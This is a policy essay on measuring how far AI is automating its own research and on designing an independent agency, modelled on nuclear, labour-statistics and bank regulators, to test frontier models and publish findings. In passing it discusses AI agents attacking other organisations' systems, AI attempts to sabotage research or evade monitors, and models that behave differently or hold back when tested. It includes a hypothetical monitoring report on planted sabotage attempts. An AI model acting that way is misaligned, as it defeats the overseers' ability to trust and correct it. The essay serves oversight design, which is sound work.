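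**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the remaining 20 days would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of five.

The same formula shows how little can be inferred from Anthropic's 26%. If that work originally took 26% of the time and Claude made it ten times faster, with nothing else changed, the whole would be only about 1.3 times faster. But Claude also helps with other work, and if it made a further 64% of the work one and a half times faster, the whole would be about 1.8 times faster. This second category, "collaborates", could therefore matter more than the one in the headlines.

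Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code, and The Decoder reports that code output has risen eightfold, though the real gain in productivity is unclear. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it sees compute as another limit. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025.

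The calculation can also underestimate the gains, because it assumes that researchers keep working on the same project. When experiments take less effort, researchers can try ideas that would not have been worth testing before.

### Is AI research speeding up?

Several findings from before November suggest that AI's effect on the pace of research was still modest. Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

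Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, estimated that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. Whether a loop sustains itself depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. If each improvement makes research 10% faster but the next takes 20% more work, each step takes about 9% longer than the one before, and the loop slows down. If the next improvement takes only 5% more work, each step is about 5% shorter, and progress keeps accelerating.

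Naam, who compared benchmarks with companies' own data, sees little change in how well OpenAI's agents do on real research tasks. OpenAI says success rates generally rose between January and July. Its data are open to dispute because an AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded, and the company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers may also have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

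METR published stronger evidence of acceleration on 5 November. Anthropic had let METR's researchers interview staff and see benchmark scores for unreleased models. They found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Thezvi gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

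This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's earlier finding, because METR's estimate covers acceleration from every cause, including more compute and staff. If AI accounted for 60% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though it thought development could accelerate further. So AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic considerably, but by much less than one might guess from its current share of the work.

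The unreleased models mattered to METR's result. With only the public models, thezvi writes, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. An agency that tested only released models could have missed the acceleration.

### Quarterly filings to government

Companies currently choose what to measure, so nobody can tell from Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays which company has automated more of its research. OpenAI itself thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

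The most detailed proposal for compulsory reporting comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* borrows from American securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and disclose major events between them. An AI developer would send the government a confidential report on research automation every quarter and would have four business days to report a material change. If a company discovered on Monday 1 March 2027 that its agents had begun to do a whole stage of research alone, its report would be due on Friday 5 March.

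The duty would cover companies that had started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. There would be no revenue test, so a laboratory that had billions from investors but no product would have to file. A company would also have to report on models it used only internally.

ARI wants the filings to rely on quantities that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. A company's own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work its agents had done, would only supplement them. Chan and colleagues describe 14 possible measures and pick out four as promising for confidential reports to government: AI use in high-stakes decisions, AI attempts to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of research spending.

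| What the company reports | How officials could check it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research compute used for autonomous work | Compare it with records from the computing clusters | More efficient agents could do more work with a smaller share |
| Share of agents' output that a person reviewed | Draw random samples and look for signs of real review | Staff may approve work without reading it |
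| AI's role in decisions about training and release | Read decision records and interview staff | Staff may not know how much a colleague relied on AI |
| Number and severity of AI attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Test whether the monitors catch planted attempts | Better detection raises the number |
| Compute spending as a share of all AI research spending | Use audited accounts | Chip prices and salaries also affect it |

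The measures are more useful together. For example, Chan and colleagues would worry if AI took a larger role in high-stakes decisions while more of its work proved defective.

Compute figures also need to be broken down by model. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used by Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total was almost unchanged. An official who saw only the total would have missed the restriction, and the Astra figure alone might have led them to think that research had slowed sharply.

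ARI would also require companies to report on human oversight. The test is whether people can and do intervene before AI output enters the wider research process, with enough time and information to assess each action. No company working at Anthropic's scale could pass if the test were applied literally, since a billion decisions in August comes to more than 32 million a day. Regulators would have to apply it to larger units of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to the company's shared code.

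### Checking the figures

Under ARI's plan, companies would keep the underlying records, and officials could examine them or send an accredited verifier. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone, and they would be protected if they corrected an honest mistake. They would therefore have less reason to hide bad news than under the AI Kill Switch Act, where an honest report could lead to a shutdown.

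Some checks would be fairly cheap. Officials could test Anthropic's index by drawing 200 pieces of work at random and having people rate them without seeing the AI's ratings. If the true share at the "leads" level were 26%, the share in the sample would usually be within about six percentage points of that. A sample this size would be too small to detect a small change between quarters, but it would expose a badly inflated figure.

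Outsiders have some experience of using confidential evidence to check claims about automation. In May 2026 METR published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of Anthropic's February report on the risks from automated research. METR received unpublished material, including an internal review, results from the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the questions from a staff survey. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). But this review, like METR's study of the Hugging Face attack, depended on the company's consent.

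### Trade secrets, rivals and gaming

Companies have good reason to protect some of this information. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post quoted by ETV Bharat. He wrote that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to thezvi, the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

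Officials would see information in the confidential filings that the public could not. ARI would exempt trade secrets in the filings from public records requests and require the filings to be secured according to their sensitivity. Companies would publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would publish combined figures on automation, which would have the same small-numbers problem as the states' incident totals.

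A leak or a hack would be more serious, because one government office would hold sensitive information about every leading developer. The safest approach is to limit the quarterly filings to quantities and leave out methods. A rival would gain much less from learning that a company uses 40% of its research compute for autonomous work than from learning how its agents design experiments. If officials needed to know the methods, they could examine them on the company's premises without taking copies. Illinois allows companies to set the same conditions for their auditors.

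Gaming the definitions is harder to prevent. Suppose a company has 100 tasks of equal size and AI leads 26 of them. If staff record each of those 26 as three smaller tasks, AI leads 78 of 152, or 51%, although the work hasn't changed. A company that wanted to look less automated could split up the human tasks instead. It could also have an employee click "approve" at the end of a fully autonomous process and report the process as supervised.

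Measuring compute avoids the problem of counting tasks, but a company could still argue about which work is autonomous. The regulator would have to set the rules before companies reported, and recalculate past figures whenever it changed the rules. ARI would put only the broad categories in the statute and leave the details to regulation, so that the regulator could update the filing requirements as companies change how they build AI. Frequent revisions would make years harder to compare, so the regulator should keep at least a few measures unchanged even after better ones appear.

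## Reactor ratings, employment statistics and bank stress tests

An agency that collected figures from AI developers would have to persuade readers that neither the companies nor the government had shaped what it published. Three American institutions have dealt with this problem for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rates the safety of individual reactors, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports monthly on employment, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, publishes estimates of how named banks would fare in a severe recession.

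### Separating the regulator from the promoter

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry. During the 1960s a growing number of critics called its rules on radiation and reactor safety too weak. By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. Supporters presumably saw that a safety approval would reassure few people if it came from an agency that also promoted the technology.

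President Ford signed the law that split the commission on 11 October 1974, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) record in an official history. The law gave research and development to an administration that later became part of the Department of Energy, and regulation to the NRC. Under the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party, and none may hold another job. The president can remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress also gave the NRC its own research office so that it would not have to rely on the promoters of nuclear power for technical advice.

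Japan separated nuclear regulation from promotion only after the Fukushima meltdown of 2011. Before the accident, its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, Nilsen (2026) reports that Japanese courts later blamed collusion between the government and the plant's operator, which regulators had in effect allowed to police itself.

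American oversight of AI now resembles the arrangement for nuclear power that Congress ended in 1974. The government's testing centre, CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the Super Intelligence Force must both report on AI's risks and keep the country ahead. Even honest officials with both jobs will have a reason to ask for another test if a bad result would delay a product their department wants to succeed.

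### Inspectors, colours and a published response

The NRC has kept inspectors permanently at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors, and in 2022 the NRC had about 150 in total. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch repairs and hear employees' safety concerns. To keep them objective, the agency discourages them from socialising with plant staff and limits them to seven years at any one plant. But each move wastes some of an inspector's knowledge of the plant. An NRC (1997) staff paper weighed objectivity against continuity at a time when resident inspectors were becoming less experienced and leaving faster.

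A resident inspector at OpenAI might have questioned its decision to resume hacking tests in July 2026, days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The inspector would need access to the company's logs and monitoring systems, software for searching them, and the right to question staff, because nobody can supervise AI research by walking around an office.

Half of a reactor's rating comes from inspectors' findings and half from performance indicators that plants submit every three months. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* lists seven areas, including emergency preparedness, radiation safety and security. Each finding or indicator receives a colour, from green (little or no effect on safety) through white and yellow to red, and the NRC posts the colours on its website.

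The agency also publishes in advance how it will respond. The table below simplifies its Action Matrix, which the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out in full.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results green, apart from white findings the operator identified itself | Standard inspections |
| 2 | Other white results | Checks the operator's analysis of the causes |
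| 3 | One yellow result | Inspects more widely and normally meets the operator in public |
| 4 | More than one yellow result, or a red one | Inspects in depth, obtains written commitments and considers orders, including a shutdown |
| 5 | Performance the NRC judges unacceptable | Orders a shutdown |

Several rules make the matrix hard to game. If an indicator returns to green before inspectors have checked the repair, the earlier colour still counts. A finding also counts while the operator appeals against it. Officials may depart from the prescribed response, but the agency's top manager must approve the departure and the NRC must publish the reasons. This last rule would suit an AI agency well, because officials would keep their discretion but the public would see when and why they used it.

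The matrix replaced a system that scored each reactor about once every two years. Regulators could put poor performers on a watch list, but this led to little beyond observation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on the watch list for nearly eight of the old system's last ten years.

According to its *Action Matrix* page, the NRC withholds details of security problems that could help an attacker. It still publishes the cover letters of security inspection reports, so the public knows that an inspection took place.

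The comparison between reactors and AI models has limits. The average American nuclear plant is about 42 years old, while AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a quarterly rating would often describe a model that customers had stopped using. Rating a company's practices, such as its monitoring of agents and its protection of model weights, would make more sense. A shutdown order is also much more effective against a reactor, because nobody can copy a reactor. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a faulty pump raises the chance of an accident, but nobody can yet do this for a faulty AI safeguard, so an AI agency's colour ratings would depend more on judgement.

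### Looser reactor oversight in 2026

The NRC's commissioners relaxed this system in January 2026 (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They stopped counting white findings that an operator had identified itself, which gives operators a reason to look for problems. They also decided that several white results would no longer put a reactor in column 3, so a reactor with four of them now stays in column 2.

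In March they voted for changes that, together with earlier and proposed ones, cut standard inspection hours by 38%, but they kept the two resident inspectors at each plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut by pointing to 25 years of improving performance and to inspections that found very little. The NRC also expects inspectors to document fewer findings of very low significance. If the number of findings falls in 2027, readers will not know how much of the fall reflects safer plants. An AI agency that changed its methods should publish results under both the old and new rules for at least a year.

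The NRC may be right that it was over-inspecting. But plants may have performed well partly because inspectors were there, so past results cannot show how plants would perform with fewer visits. One NRC employee told Nilsen, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, said the agency would have to check that it had done the right thing, though he did not object to the reduction itself.

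Such a decision is easier to believe when the agency is independent, and the NRC is less independent than it was. Nilsen reports that the White House budget office can now review and approve reactor safety rules, after an executive order from President Trump. The NRC cites both that order and the safety record to explain the cuts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the commissioners would have cut based on the evidence alone.

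### Employment statistics and a dismissal

The BLS publishes its employment report at 8.30 a.m., usually on the first Friday of the month, and announces the dates well in advance, so a government cannot hold back bad figures until after an election. A federal directive also limits who sees the figures early. The president's economic advisers usually receive them the day before, and other officials must not comment until after publication. These limits depend partly on officials choosing to respect them. In June 2018 Trump wrote on Twitter, about an hour before a strong report, that he was looking forward to seeing the numbers, and bond yields rose. Britain's Office for National Statistics had ended ministers' routine early access in 2017.

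The BLS also revises its figures on a schedule. Its first estimate for a month relies on the employers that answered in time. It updates that estimate in each of the next two months as more answers arrive, and once a year it checks its count against tax records that cover nearly every job.

On 1 August 2025 the BLS reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He claimed the figures were "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. Bloomberg Law's *Former BLS Chief Recounts Shock of Getting Fired Over Jobs Data* (2025) reports that she first heard of her dismissal from a journalist, and that the official notice was a short email. William Beach, who had held the post under Trump, said a commissioner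 doesn't see the numbers until two days before publication.

The American Statistical Association (2025) compared the dismissal to "blaming your doctor for your diagnosis". In the Fiscal Times' *Trump's Firing BLS Chief Carries Big Risks Experts Warn* (2025), JPMorgan's chief US economist warned of risks to monetary policy and financial stability, and said private data could not replace high-quality federal figures. Government Executive's *The neutrality of the agency has been eliminated* (2025) reported that staff at the BLS and other agencies feared interference in their own work.

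The law gave McEntarfer little protection. A commissioner serves for four years "unless sooner removed", and the president does not have to give a reason. The bureau is part of the Labor Department, and its autonomy rested largely on convention.

The bureau kept following its procedures and publishing its figures after McEntarfer lost her job as commissioner. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary revision that cut its estimate of jobs in March 2025 by 911,000. Most of the months covered by the revision fell under President Biden, so it was a weak test of whether staff would publish more bad news for Trump. The lasting damage may be that future commissioners and people who read the figures know what happened to McEntarfer.

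An AI agency could adopt set release dates and routine revisions, as the BLS does, but it could not expect its figures to be as accurate. The BLS surveys about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, and people roughly agree on what a job is, whereas AI has only a handful of leading developers and no agreed unit of capability. Most importantly, the BLS can later check its estimates against tax records, and an AI agency would have no equivalent record of what last year's models could do.

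### Bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve's stress tests estimate how much capital large banks would lose in a severe recession. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses. Each year the Fed designs a hypothetical recession, which in 2025 included unemployment of 10% and a 33% fall in house prices. Banks supply detailed data on their loans and investments, and the Fed projects their losses with its own models. It publishes the results for each named bank after the markets close.

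Each bank's stress test result sets a specific capital requirement. If a bank's main capital ratio would fall from 13% to 10%, the bank must hold a buffer equal to that three-point drop plus a year of planned dividends. Dividends worth half a point would bring the buffer to 3.5 points, and adding the basic minimum of 4.5% would bring the total to 8%. Any bank can work out what its result means, as a reactor operator can from the Action Matrix.

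The Fed first published such results in May 2009, during a financial crisis. It examined 19 companies and found that ten needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital. Naming weak banks during a panic could have caused runs, but the Treasury had promised to supply capital the banks could not raise, and investors seem to have found the results reassuring. A lenient test can undermine confidence. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

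The Fed has traditionally withheld the full details of its models so that banks could not arrange their loans to suit them. Banking groups sued over this secrecy in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models for comment. An AI agency would face the same dispute, because developers could train for a published test but could not easily challenge an unfair result from a secret one.

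The Fed does not publish its supervisors' ratings of banks or the warnings behind them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Fed disclosed that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings. Depositors had not known about them, though publishing them might only have started the run sooner. The bank was not yet due for a stress test. Recent test scenarios would probably have missed its main weakness anyway, because they assumed falling interest rates and the bank lost money because rates rose. An AI agency that tested only for dangers it had already thought of could likewise miss others.

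Stress tests show that an official body can publish findings about named firms without wrecking the market. An AI agency would need to time its publications just as carefully, because several AI developers are listed companies and a bad result could move their share prices. The remedy is harder to copy. A weak bank can raise a known amount of capital, but a developer whose model helps with weapons has no equivalent standard fix. Publishing the weakness might also help criminals exploit it before the developer has repaired it. Some AI models also behave differently when they are being tested, a problem that bank examiners don't have with loans.

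### Ministry or independent body

A testing body inside a ministry can act quickly and has a minister who answers to the legislature for its mistakes. It also gets help from the rest of the government, including the intelligence services. But readers will discount its findings whenever they suit the minister.

Independence makes an agency slower and somewhat less accountable. Five commissioners who vote on everything would struggle to respond quickly to AI agents attacking a hospital, and voters cannot remove a commissioner who makes a bad decision. It therefore makes sense for a minister or a named official to handle emergencies and for an independent body to decide what the public report contains. That body should be free to publish without the government's approval, and it should release its report to ministers and the public at nearly the same time.

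An agency's independence depends more on its statute than on where it sits in government. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had autonomy in practice for decades inside the Department of Labor, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has lost some of its independence even though its place in government has not changed.

### Separate testers, regulators and publishers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors, rates them, publishes the ratings and issues orders, so what its inspectors learn reaches the people who can act on it. The drawback is that every rating has negative consequences for the operator, which therefore has good reason to fight it.

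The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) only produces statistics. The law forbids it from using an employer's answers for enforcement, and a BLS employee who discloses them can go to prison for up to five years, so employers have little reason to lie. AI developers might also be more candid with a body that could not punish them, but a promise of total secrecy would be unacceptable if the body learned that a model was about to cause a disaster.

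Two bodies look better than one or three. The first would test models and publish findings, and the second would write rules and issue orders. The first would keep developers' information confidential but would have to tell the second about any imminent catastrophic danger. A third body that only published findings would separate the writers from the testers who understood the results, and there are too few experts to staff it well. Developers would also have to answer many of the same questions three times.

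### Appointing and removing the head

A fixed term longer than the president's would prevent each new administration from automatically choosing the agency's head. The statute could also require the president to give written reasons for a dismissal. But legal limits on dismissal may not stop a president. In June 2025 Trump removed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of the grounds for removal in the 1974 Act.

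The courts might not uphold a law protecting the agency's head from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal without cause. In 2025 it let Trump keep members of two boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. The head of a body that only tested and published might have a better case, because the Court stressed in 2020 how much executive power the director held, but that argument is untested.

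Congress could instead assign the public report to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot dismiss the head of that office, who serves for 15 years. The office could not give orders to companies, since the Constitution reserves such powers for the executive, and it might struggle to recruit AI testers. But it would be better protected from presidents who disliked the report.

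The BLS case suggests protecting the work as well as the person. The statute could fix the publication dates, give a named career official the final say on the figures, and require publication even when the agency has no permanent head. Such a rule would have helped CAISSI in 2026.

### Funding by budget or levy

Congress can cut the funding of an agency that depends on annual appropriations. A levy on developers would reduce that risk, and New York already plans one for its new office. If a federal agency cost $150 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $30 million, or 0.6% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue. But if two developers merged, the agency could lose a fifth of its income unless the remaining companies paid more.

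The NRC recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, but it still needs Congress's permission to spend the money, and it has had to suspend normal operations when that permission lapsed. A president can also use fees to hurry a regulator. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) describes an executive order that caps decisions on new reactors at 18 months and enforces the cap by limiting the fees the NRC can recover.

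The Federal Reserve is better protected because it funds itself and needs no annual appropriation. Congress is unlikely to give a new AI agency that much freedom. A reasonable compromise would be to fund the agency through a levy set by a formula in the statute, give it spending authority for several years at a time, and keep fees independent of the speed or outcome of a test.

### Pay and recruitment

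The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than a leading AI company pays experienced researchers. Congress already lets bank and securities regulators set their own, higher pay scales. Twenty-four specialists at $500,000 each would cost $12 million a year, which is small compared with the industry's spending but more than CAISSI's entire budget.

Many of these people would have to come from the companies they examine, because few others have trained a frontier model. They should sell any shares in AI developers and not examine their former employer's models for a year or two. A similar rule should apply when they leave, so that nobody writes a lenient report in the hope of a job. If the restrictions last too long, good candidates will refuse to join.

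Rotating inspectors between AI companies is more awkward than rotating them between nuclear plants, where they learn few secrets that would help one plant compete with another. An inspector who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI might know exactly how Anthropic trained its next model. The agency could keep inspectors at headquarters between postings until much of what they know is out of date.

### Capture by industry or by politics

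An agency is captured when it begins to serve someone other than the public. Barnett lists the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, though he considers it reversible. Political capture is at least as plausible, since the president dismissed a statistician over a jobs report and a federal judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

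Protecting the agency from capture by politicians can make capture by industry more likely, and vice versa. Funding it through a levy on developers makes it less dependent on politicians but more dependent on developers. Placing it close to the president gives it the authority to resist a large company but also makes political interference easier.

Outside checks help counter both. The agency should publish its methods, record disagreements among its experts, and log every meeting at which a company or a minister discussed an unpublished result. Outsiders could also repeat some of its tests on open-weight models. If their results matched the agency's, readers would have more reason to trust its results for models that only it could test.

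### Access to secret information

An AI agency would need companies' trade secrets, details of dangerous capabilities and sometimes classified intelligence, so some of its staff would need security clearances. An intelligence service already has staff with clearances, but it normally keeps its work secret, and the tests under Trump's order of June 2026 are classified.

A civilian agency with a small cleared unit would be a better publisher. The 1974 Act gave every NRC commissioner full access to the information needed for the job, so a chairman cannot withhold it from colleagues. Each member of an AI board should have the same right. When the board must withhold a finding, it can follow the NRC's practice on security and disclose that it did a test. It could also publish the test's broad subject and a date for reconsidering the secrecy.

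### The case against a dedicated agency

AI is a general-purpose technology. A hospital's diagnostic tool, a bank's credit model and a coding agent may have little in common beyond how engineers built them. Governments have no single agency for everything that runs on software, and an agency for all of AI would be enormous and would know little about most of what it regulated.

This argument is good against a broad agency but much weaker against one that deals only with frontier models and their developers. The NRC oversees reactors and leaves the factories and hospitals that use their electricity to other regulators. An AI statute would need equally firm limits, because agencies tend to take on more work over time.

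A second objection is that regulators already exist for medicines, cars, banks and consumer protection. They understand the harms in their fields, and a new agency would compete with them for scarce experts. But they mostly deal with AI once it is a product. None of them was responsible for monitoring the training and testing in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. One agency could test a model once and share the results, which would cost less than giving every regulator its own laboratory. The regulators who know a particular use should still make the decisions about it.

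Opponents also say it is too early. The science of testing is immature, and METR's enlarged set of tasks became too easy within weeks. An agency that must justify its existence may write rules before it understands the problem, and those rules could outlast the technology they were meant for. These objections count strongly against detailed technical standards but much less against measurement, which would help lawmakers decide whether they need any standards.

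Measurement can also do harm, because developers will train their models to do well on an official test, even a poor one. Congress could make the agency's mandate expire after five years unless an independent review supported renewing it. The deadline would give companies a chance to lobby to abolish the agency, but it would also force the agency to show that its reports had been useful.

Finally, a new agency could help the companies that already dominate the industry. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $5 billion and 4% for one with $50 million. Large developers would also supply most of the agency's recruits and know its staff best. Critics point to nuclear power, where the NRC approved no new reactor for construction for more than 30 years before 2012. Part of the reason is that few companies applied, because construction costs rose and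 electricity demand grew more slowly. The NRC also has to approve a reactor before construction, whereas an agency that tests models and publishes the results would not need to license anyone. It could test small companies' models for free.

Incumbents also have an advantage when there is no agency. A start-up with the same concern about Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026 would have had more trouble reaching the White House than Amazon did.

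## What a regular public report would contain

No government yet publishes a regular report covering everything a legislator would want to know about frontier AI. The example below draws on existing practice and published proposals, and no agency has adopted it. An agency would be short of experts, so it should first check what other bodies already publish to avoid repeating their work.

### What existing reports supply

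The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on the full range of risks from general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. It is 220 pages long, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview with the report's chair. A review this large can weigh studies with differing results. For example, Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari* reports that the review found no clear evidence that chatbots cause mental health problems, though it suggested that vulnerable people tend to use them more heavily.

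A newer body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published a preliminary report in July. The report links chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. That is compatible with the earlier finding, because documented cases do not show how often chatbots cause such harm.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, and its *Preliminary Report* included only findings with broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel's work may be most useful to governments that cannot test models themselves, which the panel says is most of them. The General Assembly barred the panel from covering military uses. According to the UN's page on the report, the panel will publish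 briefs on particular subjects and another annual report in time for a meeting in May 2027.

The UN panel takes several figures from the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. One is a count of notable AI models produced in 2025: 59 from American institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Companies produced 91% of them. Such counts, like Epoch's database, miss models that companies have not announced.

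The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, first published its AI capability indicators in June 2025. They rate AI on nine human abilities, from language to robotics, using five levels for each. A school system could use such a scale to plan its curriculum, but AI might improve a lot without moving up a level.

These publications share sources more than it appears. The UN panel charts test scores using Epoch's data, takes its figure for the length of software tasks from a single study, and repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel. Legislators who see the same rapid progress in several reports may therefore be seeing the same measurements repeated.

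None of these bodies can make a company hand over information. An agency could therefore leave reviews of published research to others and concentrate on what it can learn only through testing or legal powers.

### The specimen report

The report could draw on an academic proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which sorts what developers should report into three groups. Information about development and deployment, such as planned training runs, would go only to government. Information about risks and harms, and about measures to reduce them, would also go to other participating developers and independent experts. Several of the contributors worked at Google DeepMind, so the list reflects some knowledge of what a developer could supply.

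*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests tracking the use of AI in the economy with data from the companies that host models, broken down by industry and region.

| Entry | Measure | Source | Legal power needed | Published | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability by domain | Share of tasks solved in hacking, biology and other fields, beside human scores | Agency's tests | Right to test models before and after release | Scores, with names for released models | Test questions and dangerous methods |
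| Speed of change | Doubling time of task length at 50% and 80% success | Repeated tests on comparable tasks | The same right, for each new leading model | Estimate, interval and earlier estimates | Secret tasks |
| Unreleased models in aggregate | Gap between the best internal and best public models | Developers' filings and agency's tests | Duty to report internal models and allow tests | Approximate gap across the industry | Names, release plans and individual scores |
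| Research automation | Share of research compute used for autonomous work; share of output people review | Quarterly filings and sample checks | Duty to file, keep records and allow inspection | Combined figures and a summary of human oversight | Research methods and company figures |
| Computing resources | Total AI computing capacity; size of the largest training runs | Developers and data centre operators | Duty to report large clusters and training runs | National totals and broad size bands | Security details and future plans |
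| Strength of safeguards | Specialist hours needed to find a universal jailbreak | Agency's testers | Access to models with their normal safeguards | Results by model, after time for repairs | The jailbreak itself |
| Ability to monitor models | Share of planted sabotage attempts that monitors catch | Tests in copies of developers' systems | Right to test internal systems | Overall result and range | Individual results and how attempts succeeded |
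| Incidents | Number by type and severity, including near misses; time taken to notice | Mandatory reports, complaints and whistleblowers | Duty to report, including during training | Totals, plus accounts of serious cases | Informants and unrepaired weaknesses |
| Open-weight and foreign models | Months behind the leading closed American models | Agency's tests | None for downloadable models; consent for most others | Scores and estimated gap | Classified intelligence |
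| Use in the economy | Share of firms using AI; use by industry and region | Business surveys and totals from model hosts | Power to require survey answers and usage totals | Industry and regional totals | Individual firms' answers and users' messages |

An American agency could write the entry on open-weight models without new legislation, as CAISI has shown. A testing body with voluntary access could provide much of the material on capability and safeguards, as the UK institute does, though it might lose that access just before an important release. Without legal powers, the agency would have to rely on what companies chose to share for the entries on unreleased models, research automation and monitoring.

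The economic entry would fit existing practice most easily. Stein and colleagues note that Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives combined data from payment companies and can require businesses to answer surveys. Companies that host AI models could supply similar totals on AI use without showing officials anyone's messages. These totals would leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers, so the agency would also need surveys.

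The agency should publish employment figures beside the usage figures but avoid treating one as the cause of the other, because high use in an industry does not show that AI is destroying jobs there. The UN panel cites American research that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish research found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

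Comparing two entries can also reveal what neither shows alone. Whittlestone and Clark suggested comparing the growth of AI for attacking computer systems with the growth of AI for defending them. If models were getting better at finding flaws much faster than at repairing them, a government might pay for more work on repairs.

### One entry in full

This is how the entry on monitoring might read. The date, results and events are all hypothetical.

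> **Monitoring of AI agents inside companies, second quarter of 2028**
>
> Monitors at four developers caught 164 of 200 planted sabotage attempts, or 82%, with results for individual developers ranging from 62% to 94%. The 95% confidence interval is 76% to 87%, assuming that the attempts were independent. If similar attempts tended to succeed together, the true interval is wider. Agency staff worked in a sealed copy of each developer's systems and told the developer's most capable internal model to sabotage 50 research tasks without being caught. Each developer kept its monitors at their everyday settings, so that it could not improve its result by flagging everything. Last quarter, monitors caught 180 of 200 attempts, or 90%. The fall was eight percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1 to 15 points. Three of the developers had begun using new models. The agency would doubt that monitoring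 had got worse if a repeat with 200 new attempts gave a result near 90%. It would treat 82% as too high if records showed that the models had recognised the exercise and held back.

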